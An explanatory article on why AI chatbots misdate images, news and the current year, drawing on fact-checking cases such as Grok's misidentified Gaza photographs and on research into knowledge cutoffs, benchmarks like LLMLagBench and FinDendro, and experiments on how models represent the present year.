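# How AI models judge whether news, images and videos are current, and why they get dates wrong

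## What a model must know to call something current

People ask chatbots whether an event really happened, or whether a picture in their feed is recent. The answer depends on several dates: today's date, the date the model's knowledge ends, the dates of any web pages it consults, and the date the picture was taken. Chatbots sometimes get each of these wrong, and a single wrong date can make the answer wrong.

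*Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, describes how Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, gave the wrong date and place for a photograph of an emaciated girl. AFP photojournalist Omar al-Qattaa took the picture in Gaza City on 2 August 2025, and it shows nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms. When X users asked where it came from, Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni child, in October 2018. Grok also gave a convincing but wrong photo credit, to Tyler Hicks of the New York Times, according to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (2025). Other users accused Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually acknowledged the mistake, but the next day it again told people who asked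 that the picture came from Yemen.

Requests like these are common. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. An earlier version of that study, *@Grok Is This True?*, reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which chatbot verdicts changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. Most requests concern written claims. In Wack and Warren's own sample, from early 2026, about 5% of the answered queries asked whether an image or video was authentic.

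### Training, images and retrieval

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. Developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts well across an enormous body of writing, the training data. They stop collecting that writing at some date, and the parameters hold no record of anything later. The date a developer gives for this is the stated cutoff. It can differ from the effective cutoff, the date after which the model's measured knowledge of events declines. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists December 2023 as the cutoff for one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. A photograph from August 2025 is twenty months newer than anything in that model's training data. People use a model for months or years after its training ends, and because it has no internal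 clock, it has to guess today's date unless someone supplies it.

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. It converts a picture into numbers that its language model can process alongside words, and it learns to link visual patterns to descriptions by training on captioned pictures. This lets it describe a starving child and sometimes recognise a famous photograph. Dating an unfamiliar photograph is harder, because a child in her mother's arms looks much the same in 2018 as in 2025. A picture from after the training cutoff cannot be in the training data, but well-known older pictures of similar scenes often are, so the model's closest match is likely to be an old picture.

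That would explain the Gaza error, though the evidence is indirect. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, looked into a different picture, taken by Abdel Kareem Hana in Gaza City on 26 July 2025 for the Associated Press. Grok had dated it to August 2014 and identified the girl in it as a Yazidi refugee fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq. Dirga found a girl of similar age and features in Reuters photographs of Yazidi refugees from 2014, but no picture that matched. Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, suspected a different but compatible cause. Grok's published instructions were to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, which might have led it to discount the news agency's caption.

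The main way around the cutoff is retrieval, which means fetching documents or web pages and giving them to the model before it answers. The fetched text affects one answer but doesn't change the model's parameters, which may be why Grok's corrections did not last. On 28 July 2025, after other users objected and added context notes, Grok cited the Associated Press archive and dated Hana's picture correctly. The next day, Grok again described the picture as showing a Yazidi girl.

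Retrieval also depends on someone having published the answer. When a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, social media posts dismissed real footage of the aftermath as recycled material from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, began tracing the footage to the school within hours. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counted Grok replies that mentioned the service, finding three the day before the strike, 147 on the day and 214 the day after. The counts cover all wartime topics and don't measure accuracy, but some of the replies correctly identified the Minab footage. However, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records reports that Grok and Google's Gemini both misidentified an authentic photograph of graves for the Minab victims as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia.

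### The dates attached to one photograph

"When is this from?" can mean several things. For al-Qattaa's photograph of Mariam Dawwas the possible answers are these:

| Date | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | When the thing the picture illustrates took place | The hunger in Gaza in the summer of 2025, a period of weeks or months |
| Capture date | When the photographer took the picture | 2 August 2025 |
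| First publication | When the picture first appeared in public | No later than 3 August 2025 |
| Repost date | When a given user shared it | 3 August 2025 for Caron's post |
| Current date | When someone asks the question | Different for every user |

Four of these dates come in a fixed order, because nobody can publish a picture before it exists, repost it before it is published, or ask about a repost that has not happened yet. Any dated copy therefore sets a latest possible capture date, but not an earliest one. A genuine 2018 copy of the Dawwas photograph would have proved Caron wrong, while failing to find one would have left the question open. Reverse image search can look for earlier copies by taking an image and returning pages that carry the same or a similar one.

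The event date doesn't have to follow this order, because someone can caption any picture with any event. It is usually the date people care about. A post is accurate about time if its picture was taken during the event named in the caption.

The current date keeps changing while the picture stays the same. On 3 August 2025 the photograph was a day old and "Gaza now" was a fair caption. Someone who reposted it with that caption in December 2026 would be passing off a sixteen-month-old picture as new, even though the name, the place and the photographer's credit would still be correct.

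### Misdated as old, misdated as new

Grok's answer about Mariam Dawwas is an example of *misdated as old*, the error of assigning a recent picture or event to the past, or denying that a recent event happened. The opposite error, *misdated as new*, is accepting an old picture or outdated fact as current. Footage of a single march in London has led to both errors.

The Metropolitan Police posted a video of demonstrators trying to get through a barrier on Whitehall during the "Unite the Kingdom" march on 13 September 2025. Grok's answer to a user was that the footage appeared to come from an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the 'Unite the Kingdom' rally* (2025) describes how the claim spread until the police rebutted it with a labelled comparison of the location. Grok had dated the same footage correctly in many other replies.

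A second march followed on 16 May 2026, and the old footage circulated as new. Full Fact (2026), the British fact-checking organisation, traced an aerial shot of packed streets to the September march. Full Fact's *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend's march* (2026) examined another clip, showing a crowd on Westminster Bridge. Some posts described it as only hours old, although the May route never crossed the river. When Full Fact asked several chatbots about a video of the September march, three Gemini models and ChatGPT all dated it to May 2026.

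Misdating a recent picture as old discredits real evidence and whoever published it. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found many people citing Grok's false dates to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. Grok also dated another of al-Qattaa's photographs, from July 2025, to Yemen in 2016, and readers accused the newspaper Libération, which had printed it, of manipulation. Misdating an old picture as new gives a false impression of a present event. Police estimated the September crowd at 110,000 to 150,000 and the May crowd at around 60,000, so anyone who took the September footage for the May march saw a turnout roughly twice the real one. In wartime, the same mistake can lead to false reports of an attack. Grok identified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv under Iranian missiles.

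The Tel Aviv example and the chatbots' answers about the May march come from a trial that Full Fact (2026) began in February. Reporters asked the chatbots a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing a fact-check on it, and asked again afterwards. They logged 39 major errors in the first five months, only some of them about dates. Some answers improved once the fact-check was online, as they should with retrieval, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still placed the September march in May. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the trial provides examples but no error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and the developer channel was unrepresentative, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the channel and added that the questions had contained links to social media posts instead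 of the image or video files. This second objection matters for questions about dates, because a chatbot that cannot open a video has little evidence of its date besides the caption.

Making a model more suspicious or more trusting reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. A model that always answers "old" never misdates an old picture as new, but it gets every recent picture wrong, and a model that always answers "new" does the reverse. If a model ignores the picture and answers "old" with probability *q*, it is wrong about a share *q* of the recent pictures and a share 1 − *q* of the old ones, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever the value of *q*. The sum falls below 1 only if the answers depend on something that distinguishes recent pictures from old ones.

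A single accuracy figure can mislead for the same reason. On a test of 90 old pictures and 10 recent ones, a model that always answers "old" scores 90%.

Wack and Warren use the same distinction from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to accept or reject. Among 19,042 posts that users had questioned and on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. If that share is roughly right, a chatbot that rejected every questioned post would be wrong about half the time. The posts made claims of every sort, few of them about dates, and the verdicts are Grok's own. When a Perplexity model checked a sample, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones among the cases it could resolve.

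### Currency as an inference

A picture or event is current if its age, *t* − *c*, is below some limit *w*, where *t* is today's date and *c* is the date the picture was taken or the event happened. The limit depends on the question. It may be a few hours for a missile strike and a month or two for a famine.

A model can rarely establish either date with certainty. It can assign probabilities to the possible values of each date, then use them to work out how probable it is that *t* − *c* falls below *w*. Suppose the model has today's date right and gives a 70% chance that the Dawwas photograph is the 2018 picture from Yemen and a 30% chance that it is from this week. The probability that the picture is current is then 30%, so "Probably old, but possibly new" would be a fair answer, while "This is from October 2018" would overstate the model's certainty.

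Either date can be wrong. In one reply about Hana's photograph, Grok wrote that it was "not from Gaza in 2025", so it had the present year right and the picture's date wrong. Models also make the reverse mistake. A model that takes the present to be December 2023 and reads a caption dated 2 August 2025 places the picture twenty months in the future, and may reject a correct caption as a fabrication.

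Since these beliefs are uncertain, a model's stated confidence in them should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model gives many dates with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Grok's replies about Hana's photograph fail even a crude version of this test, because they present two incompatible answers as near-certain and both cannot deserve that confidence. On 28 July Grok presented the 2025 date as the result of verification, and on 29 July it called the Yazidi identification "confirmed".

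Abstention means declining to give a date or a verdict because the evidence does not support one. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, gave AFP an example for the Dawwas photograph, a reply that it could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine. Chatbots sometimes abstain. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) compared four chatbots on an altered photograph from a White House dinner. Grok called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it answered and gave a mixed verdict on another 20%.

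A model that always declined to give a date would avoid both dating errors, but it would have given Caron's critics no information, even though the correct date was already in a news agency's records. A fair test therefore has to count how often a model answers as well as how often it is right.

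## Where a model's knowledge ends

A model may fail to recognise an event because it happened after the training data ends, or because it never happened. To tell these cases apart, the model needs an accurate estimate of where its knowledge ends. The date it gives when asked, called the self-reported cutoff, may differ from both the stated cutoff and the effective one.

The dates given for the end of the knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, span almost three years. OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's knowledge of the news drops in September 2023. The model's own answer, when asked for its cutoff, was September 2021.

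### Stated cutoffs

The leading models of autumn 2026 have stated cutoffs only a few months before their release dates. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
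| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 |

The date for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, and the months for the 5.5 models come from the model summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives both dates for that model. *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* gives the date when GPT-6 Astra was first released, to a limited set of organisations. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* dates its launch on Amazon's cloud service to five days later.

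Anthropic publishes two dates for the same model, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which it considers the model's knowledge broad and dependable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both. For the older Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the training data cutoff. Haiku 4.5 has therefore seen some text from the five months in between, but Anthropic does not vouch for its knowledge of them.

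A model may have seen text from after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the cutoff may apply only to pretraining, the main pass through the training text, and that developers often collect human feedback for later training stages after that date. News can also reach a model through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. In 2025 Claude's prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January of that year, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a similar notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5, about export controls that came after the model's training data ended. A model with such a prompt can appear to have learned more in training than it did.

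The release date is a firmer limit, because most developers don't change a model's parameters after releasing it. Paleka and colleagues found that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking. It was ten months for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and at most three months for Fable 5.1.

### Perplexity on dated documents

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to work out from a model's behaviour what it has learned. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way of estimating it from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

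exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Text that closely resembles something in the training data tends to score lower.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% in each month and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because that month's versions most closely match what the model learned.

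Three models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, had their lowest perplexity for that month. RedPajama's training data include a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019.

The main reason is that new web crawls also collect old copies of text. RedPajama's developers took much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl made in 2023 still picks up sites that copied a Wikipedia article in 2018 and never updated it. When Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data for Wikipedia text, more than 80% of what they found matched versions from before 2023.

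Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. Two copies of an article can both survive if they differ only in their citation numbers or spacing. Another model, FalconRW, was trained on data that excluded Wikipedia's own site, but its perplexity on Wikipedia was still lowest around January 2020, because other sites carried the articles. Deduplication can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's creators deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Deduplicating the data removed the extra copies but left many older ones, so the version of the model Pythia trained on it had an earlier effective cutoff.

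A minimum in mid-2019 shows where most of RedPajama's Wikipedia knowledge is centred, but the model may still have some knowledge of 2021. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise treating the cutoff as a spread of dates. On New York Times articles, however, they found that perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web data end. This suggests that stale copies matter more for pages that people keep rewriting than for reports that don't change after publication.

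The method needs the model's token probabilities, so in practice it works only on open models. In their 2026 study, van Adrichem and colleagues ran the same procedure on five more models.

### News questions and sudden drops

LLMLagBench uses only a model's answers, so it works on any chatbot. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them into stories, each covered by about ten outlets on average. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from these stories. The researchers read them all and kept 1,713 (about seven per week) that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. One example is when the actor Adan Canto died (8 January 2024). They rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of a holiday.

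Each model answers all the questions without searching the web and may reply "I don't know". Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

In order of event date, the marks form a noisy series that should fall where the model's knowledge ends. To find the fall, Pęzik and colleagues use PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that cuts a series into segments with different averages. A common version works like this:

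1. Give every possible segment a cost, *C*, equal to the sum of the squared differences between its marks and their average. A level stretch is cheap, and a stretch with a sudden fall in the middle is expensive.
2. Add a fixed penalty, *β*, for each cut. Without it, the cheapest solution would be to cut between any two marks that differ.
3. Go through the series from left to right and find the cheapest way to divide everything up to each point *t*. If the last cut comes after point *s*, the total is *F*(*s*) + *C*(*s*+1 … *t*) + *β*, where *F*(*s*) is the cheapest total already found for the marks up to *s*. Try each possible *s* and keep the lowest total as *F*(*t*).
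4. Discard any *s* for which *F*(*s*) + *C*(*s*+1 … *t*) is at least *F*(*t*). From then on, cutting at *t* will always be as good or better. This is the pruning, and it saves time without changing the result.

Suppose the marks are 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and the penalty for each cut is 1. The uncut series has an average of 1 and a total squared error of 4. A cut after the third mark leaves two segments with squared errors of about 0.67 each, so the total with the penalty is 2.33. Another cut before the final mark would reduce the error by 0.67 but add a penalty of 1, so the algorithm stops at one cut, without needing to be given the number of cuts in advance.

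xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 from the start of 2021 until November 2024, which is also xAI's stated cutoff. Its score then fell in two steps six weeks apart while, as one would hope, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. But when Pęzik and colleagues asked the model for its cutoff, it gave November 2023, a year too early.

GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at its September 2023 drop. It declined to answer only 32% of the questions about later events, so it usually gave an answer despite knowing little about them. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer text.

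The other models make that explanation less convincing. At least 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, show a drop in February 2023, and they are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training in the same month. They may have shared a source of web text that ended around then (the web data for Falcon and RedPajama stop in January or February 2023), or the questions may get harder from that point. The drops at the end of each model's knowledge are more informative, because they fall at different dates for different models.

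Refusals are another problem, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about anything after its stated cutoff, and the test would then measure that training instead of the model's knowledge. GPT-4o declined 99% of questions about events after its October 2023 drop. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it said there was no public record of a meeting. They then told it that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, and it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm that it knew the date rather than guessed it, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

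### Dated financial facts

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of models refusing to answer. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce one called FinDendro for people who test a model's financial forecasts on past data. Those forecasting tests are fair only if the model doesn't already know what happened. FinDendro has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 economic figures, 540 share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

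One prompt asks the model to pick the right value from four options, or from three for interest rates (raised, lowered or unchanged). Another lists each value twice, once with a statement that the model knows the answer and once with a statement that it is guessing. Comparing the responses to the two prompts shows how well the model's claims of knowing or guessing match its knowledge.

Qian and colleagues adjust the knowledge score for facts that are easy to guess. They leave out the 47% of numerical facts for which the option nearest to last month's value is correct. Because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, they weight the three possible outcomes equally. This leaves 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing would score about 27%. They place the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint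 between its 2015–2020 level and 27%. They place the end of what it claims to know at the point where its share of "I know" answers falls below half of its 2015–2020 level.

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only about 45% of them, judging by the breakdown that Qian and colleagues give. Across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know 38%. When it said it didn't know a fact from before the end of its measured knowledge, its answer was still right 75% of the time. For instance, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct $55.51.

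Share prices account for much of the gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge. GPT-5 got 59% of the share-price questions right but claimed to know the answers to only 5%. Some of these denials may be fair descriptions of an uncertain memory, since picking a price out of four is easier than recalling it. GPT-5's claims also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked for a prediction and told the model to assume an earlier date, claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy barely changed.

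The two benchmarks give these cutoffs for some well-known models:

| Model | Stated | Last drop on news questions | Knowledge of financial facts ends | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | January 2025 | not tested | November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024 | not tested | April 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | not tested | September 2021 |
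| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | early 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | mid-2021 | December 2023 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | not tested | third quarter of 2024 | October 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | not tested | third quarter of 2024 | July 2024 |

For the two models given both tests, knowledge of financial figures ends earlier than knowledge of the news, by more than two years for Llama-3.3-70B. A model's effective cutoff therefore depends on the kind of fact, so a model may be able to describe last year's election but not give last year's inflation rate.

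### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

One proposed explanation is that people keep writing about an event for years. If a quarter of all the text that will ever be written about an event appears in the first month, a model whose training data end a month after the event has seen only that quarter. Repetition helps models memorise text, so this model would know the event less well than a later one. If this were the main cause, a model's knowledge should fade gradually over the years before its cutoff.

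Several measurements show a sudden drop instead of a fade. Grok-4's average held steady for almost four years and fell at its stated cutoff. GPT-5's knowledge of financial facts lasts until the quarter of its stated cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found a similar drop on forecasting questions. The Brier score, which measures forecasting error, jumped by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at September 2024 and by about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at January 2025. Human forecasters scored about the same on questions from before and after the cutoffs (0.232 and 0.243), so the later questions weren't noticeably harder.

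This evidence is weaker than it looks. PELT fits level segments, so it turns a gradual decline into one or two steps. Grok-4's two drops could therefore be a gradual decline over a couple of months. The news questions also come from stories that many outlets covered at once, and later writing should matter least for those stories. Knowledge of minor local events might fade over a much longer period.

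There is better evidence that stale copies cause long gaps. Cheng and colleagues found them in the training data and showed that perplexity was lowest around the dates when those copies were most common. But their finding concerns old text that stays online, and is little help in judging whether new writing about old events builds up. Testing that would require counting the documents about each event by the month they appeared and comparing the counts with a model's accuracy, which none of these studies does. Accumulation remains a reasonable guess for the last few months before a cutoff, but there is little evidence that it operates over years.

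Developers' choice of training data may also matter. If OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-120B on only a little text from late 2023 and 2024, the stated cutoff would be accurate, but the model would contain little information about those months.

### Why models misplace their own cutoff

Of the 34 models with a measurable drop in LLMLagBench, about 20 reported a cutoff earlier than their last drop, and nine reported a later one. Thinning knowledge doesn't explain the early answers very well. If a model estimated its cutoff from how much it could recall, its answer should fall near the point where recall fails, but Grok-4's answer was a year earlier than that.

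A more likely explanation is that models repeat dates from their training data. Those data end before the model's release, so they don't include an announcement of its cutoff unless the developer adds one, but they do include a lot of writing about earlier chatbots. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered early versions of ChatGPT, had a stated cutoff of September 2021, and people posted many ChatGPT conversations that included that date. Six other models in the LLMLagBench results, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Amazon's Nova Lite, gave September or October 2021 at least once, though all six had knowledge of events from 2022 or later. Pęzik and colleagues offer another possibility for GPT-OSS-120B, that OpenAI trained it to make very cautious claims about its knowledge.

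Developers seem able to correct the error. GPT-4o gives its official cutoff exactly, and GPT-5 is only a month off. All four Llama models in LLMLagBench also repeat Meta's official date, but that date is three to nine months later than the last measured drop.

Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest case of a model overestimating its knowledge. Its accuracy on financial facts falls to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but Qian and colleagues found that it claims to know them until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. The Llama result is more robust than GPT-4o's, because Llama's gap stays at six or seven quarters when they use a threshold of one-third instead of one-half, while GPT-4o's grows from one quarter to six.

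The date after which a model stops claiming to know things may be a clue to where its knowledge ends. On news questions, Llama-3.3-70B has its first drop in February 2023. The model may claim to know an inflation figure from 2022 because it knows many other things about that year. Overestimating how far its knowledge reaches is the more dangerous mistake for someone asking about a recent event, because the model can then treat a gap in its knowledge as a sign that nothing happened.

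## How a model settles on the current year

A model's cutoff sets the earliest possible date for the present, but the model can't tell from it how much time has passed since. Unless someone supplies today's date, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about which year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues, at Stanford University, used two methods to measure which year models assume. Both usually give a year close to the cutoff, but their results differ when someone tries to change that year.

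### The year implied by verbs

People write "In 1960 there was" and "In 2060 there will be", so the verb shows which side of the present a year falls on. The researchers gave each model the words "In [year] there" for a long run of years and recorded the probabilities of five next words. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The associative current year is the first year for which the past forms are less likely than the others:

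min { *y* : P(was, were | *y*) < P(is, are, will | *y*) }

Suppose a model gives the past forms a 70% probability and the others 25% after "In 2022 there", but 40% and 55% after "In 2023 there". Its associative year is 2023. In the models tested, the five words together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average, so other continuations matter little.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 13 base models, which have only been pretrained. The associative year missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, and for 12 of the 13 models it fell in the cutoff year or earlier. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method missed by 2.71 years, though they designed it to date a model's knowledge of one source rather than the end of its training data.

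Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 January there") reduced the average error to nine months. More than half of that error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose verbs did not switch tense until January 2029. Without that model, the average would be under five months.

The result doesn't depend much on the wording. The verbs switched similarly after six other openings and in twelve sentences where the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

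OLMo2's training data are public, so the researchers could check where the associative year comes from. The model was pretrained first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. They counted how often each verb followed the exact words "In [year] there" in samples of each stage's data. The counts alone implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model. The associative year therefore roughly summarizes how people wrote about each year, and one could reasonably object to calling it a belief about the present.

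A model's knowledge of events gives a much worse estimate of the current year. When a prompt named an event instead of a year ("During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there"), models strongly favored past-tense verbs, even for events that were still in the future when the training data ended. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the last Summer Olympics or the latest Nobel Peace Prize. The base OLMo2 models gave a real but outdated answer to 81% of the prompts and an up-to-date one to 4%. A model can thus use verb tenses that place the present in 2023 but name a prizewinner from years earlier as the latest.

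### The year a model gives when asked

The declarative current year is the year a model states when asked. The researchers measured it by averaging the answers to ten prompts, some direct ("As of today, what is the year?") and some indirect ("Write a story, starting with the current year").

Base models do not settle on one year. The base version of OLMo2-1B chose years that averaged 2011 across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and gave its chosen year a probability of about 6%. This is unsurprising because its training text contains statements about "the current year" from many different years.

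A model's answer about the current year settles during supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which it learns from examples of requests and good replies. After this stage, OLMo2-1B answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%. Later training stages changed little.

Fine-tuning could do this by teaching the model to answer questions consistently or by showing it text full of recent dates. To separate these two effects, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on altered data. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and almost no years. Nine of the ten prompts still produced a year, always 2021, but with an average probability of only 19%. In eight other versions they shifted every year forward or back by a fixed amount, and the model's answer shifted too. When they added 200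 years, the model's answer was 2223. So learning to follow instructions leads a model to give a single answer, and the years in the fine-tuning data largely determine which one.

### Two internal mechanisms

The two measures could agree because both read from one internal record of the current year. To test this, the researchers changed the calculations inside OLMo2-7B while it was running. A model processes each word through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers attached to that word. For the associative year, the experiment worked like this:

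1. Run the model on a past year ("In 1960, there"), where it predicts "was".
2. Run it on a future year ("In 2050, there"), where it predicts a present or future verb.
3. Pick a layer, and use an algorithm trained on about 20,000 such pairs to find one direction in the numbers attached to the last part of the year.
4. Repeat the first run, replacing the value along that direction with the value from the second run, and see whether the verb changes.

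Such a direction existed from layer 4 to layer 22. Swapping one number per layer was enough to make the model treat 1960 as a future year. A random direction succeeded in only 14% of cases, the share of pairs where the verb was the same anyway. The trained direction also worked in early layers when the replacement value came from a number in a sum, such as "7 * 8 + 1945", but the effect faded in later layers. The model seems to detect a year-like number first and only later distinguish whether it is an actual year. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare the process to recalling a country's capital, with the year in place of the country and the tense in place of the capital.

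For the declarative year, the researchers used a coarser method. They set the output of five consecutive layers to zero at one word at a time and measured how this changed the probability that the answer began with "202". They tested two questions and two fill-in phrases (such as "Current year:"), each in ten variants. The first word of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, and the other important words and layers changed with the phrasing. In the verb task, by contrast, the same method had the largest effects at the year in early layers and at the final word in late ones.

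There is good evidence that the associative year has a consistent mechanism, at least in this model, but weaker evidence that the declarative year lacks one. The researchers report no swapping experiment for the declarative year, so it might have a shared direction that zeroing whole layers would miss. They also tracked only "202", so they would not have noticed if an intervention changed the answer from 2023 to 2021.

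### Attempts to change the year

If the two years depend on different mechanisms, changing one may not change the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on versions of OLMo2-1B. First, they put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt, for each of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. Second, they used the eight models fine-tuned on shifted years. Third, they edited the model's weights by calculating a small change to the parameters of chosen layers so that certain prompts produce a new answer.

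| Method | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, ordinary fine-tuning | Correct for 50.7% of targets | Correct for 1.4% |
| System prompt, after fine-tuning with a prompt that gave the year | Correct for 94.6% | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year for all eight targets | Correct for one of eight |
| Weight edit aimed at the declarative year | Correct for all eight | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
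| Weight edit aimed at the associative year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all eight |

Putting a date in the prompt worked far better when the model had been fine-tuned on prompts that included one. Those training prompts always gave the year as 2023, but the model learned to use whichever year the prompt gave.

The 1.7% figure, six target years out of 351, mostly reflects large shifts. Most of the test asked for a shift of decades or centuries, while a chatbot in use needs to move its present forward by only a year or two. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the targets. In the detailed results, a prompt giving the year as 2029 moved the associative year to exactly 2029, but one giving 2017 moved it to 2020, and one giving 2041 moved it only to 2024. The study therefore shows that a prompt cannot move the associative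 year far, but leaves open how well it can move it by a year or two.

Larger models did not consistently solve the problem. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct year for every target and used verbs that matched it for 53.3%, the best result of any model tested. Qwen3.5-9B also gave every year correctly, but its verbs matched for only 1.1%. Google's Gemma3-27B gave the correct year for 29.6% of targets and used matching verbs for 25.6%, although the smaller Gemma3-12B gave the correct year for 98.6%.

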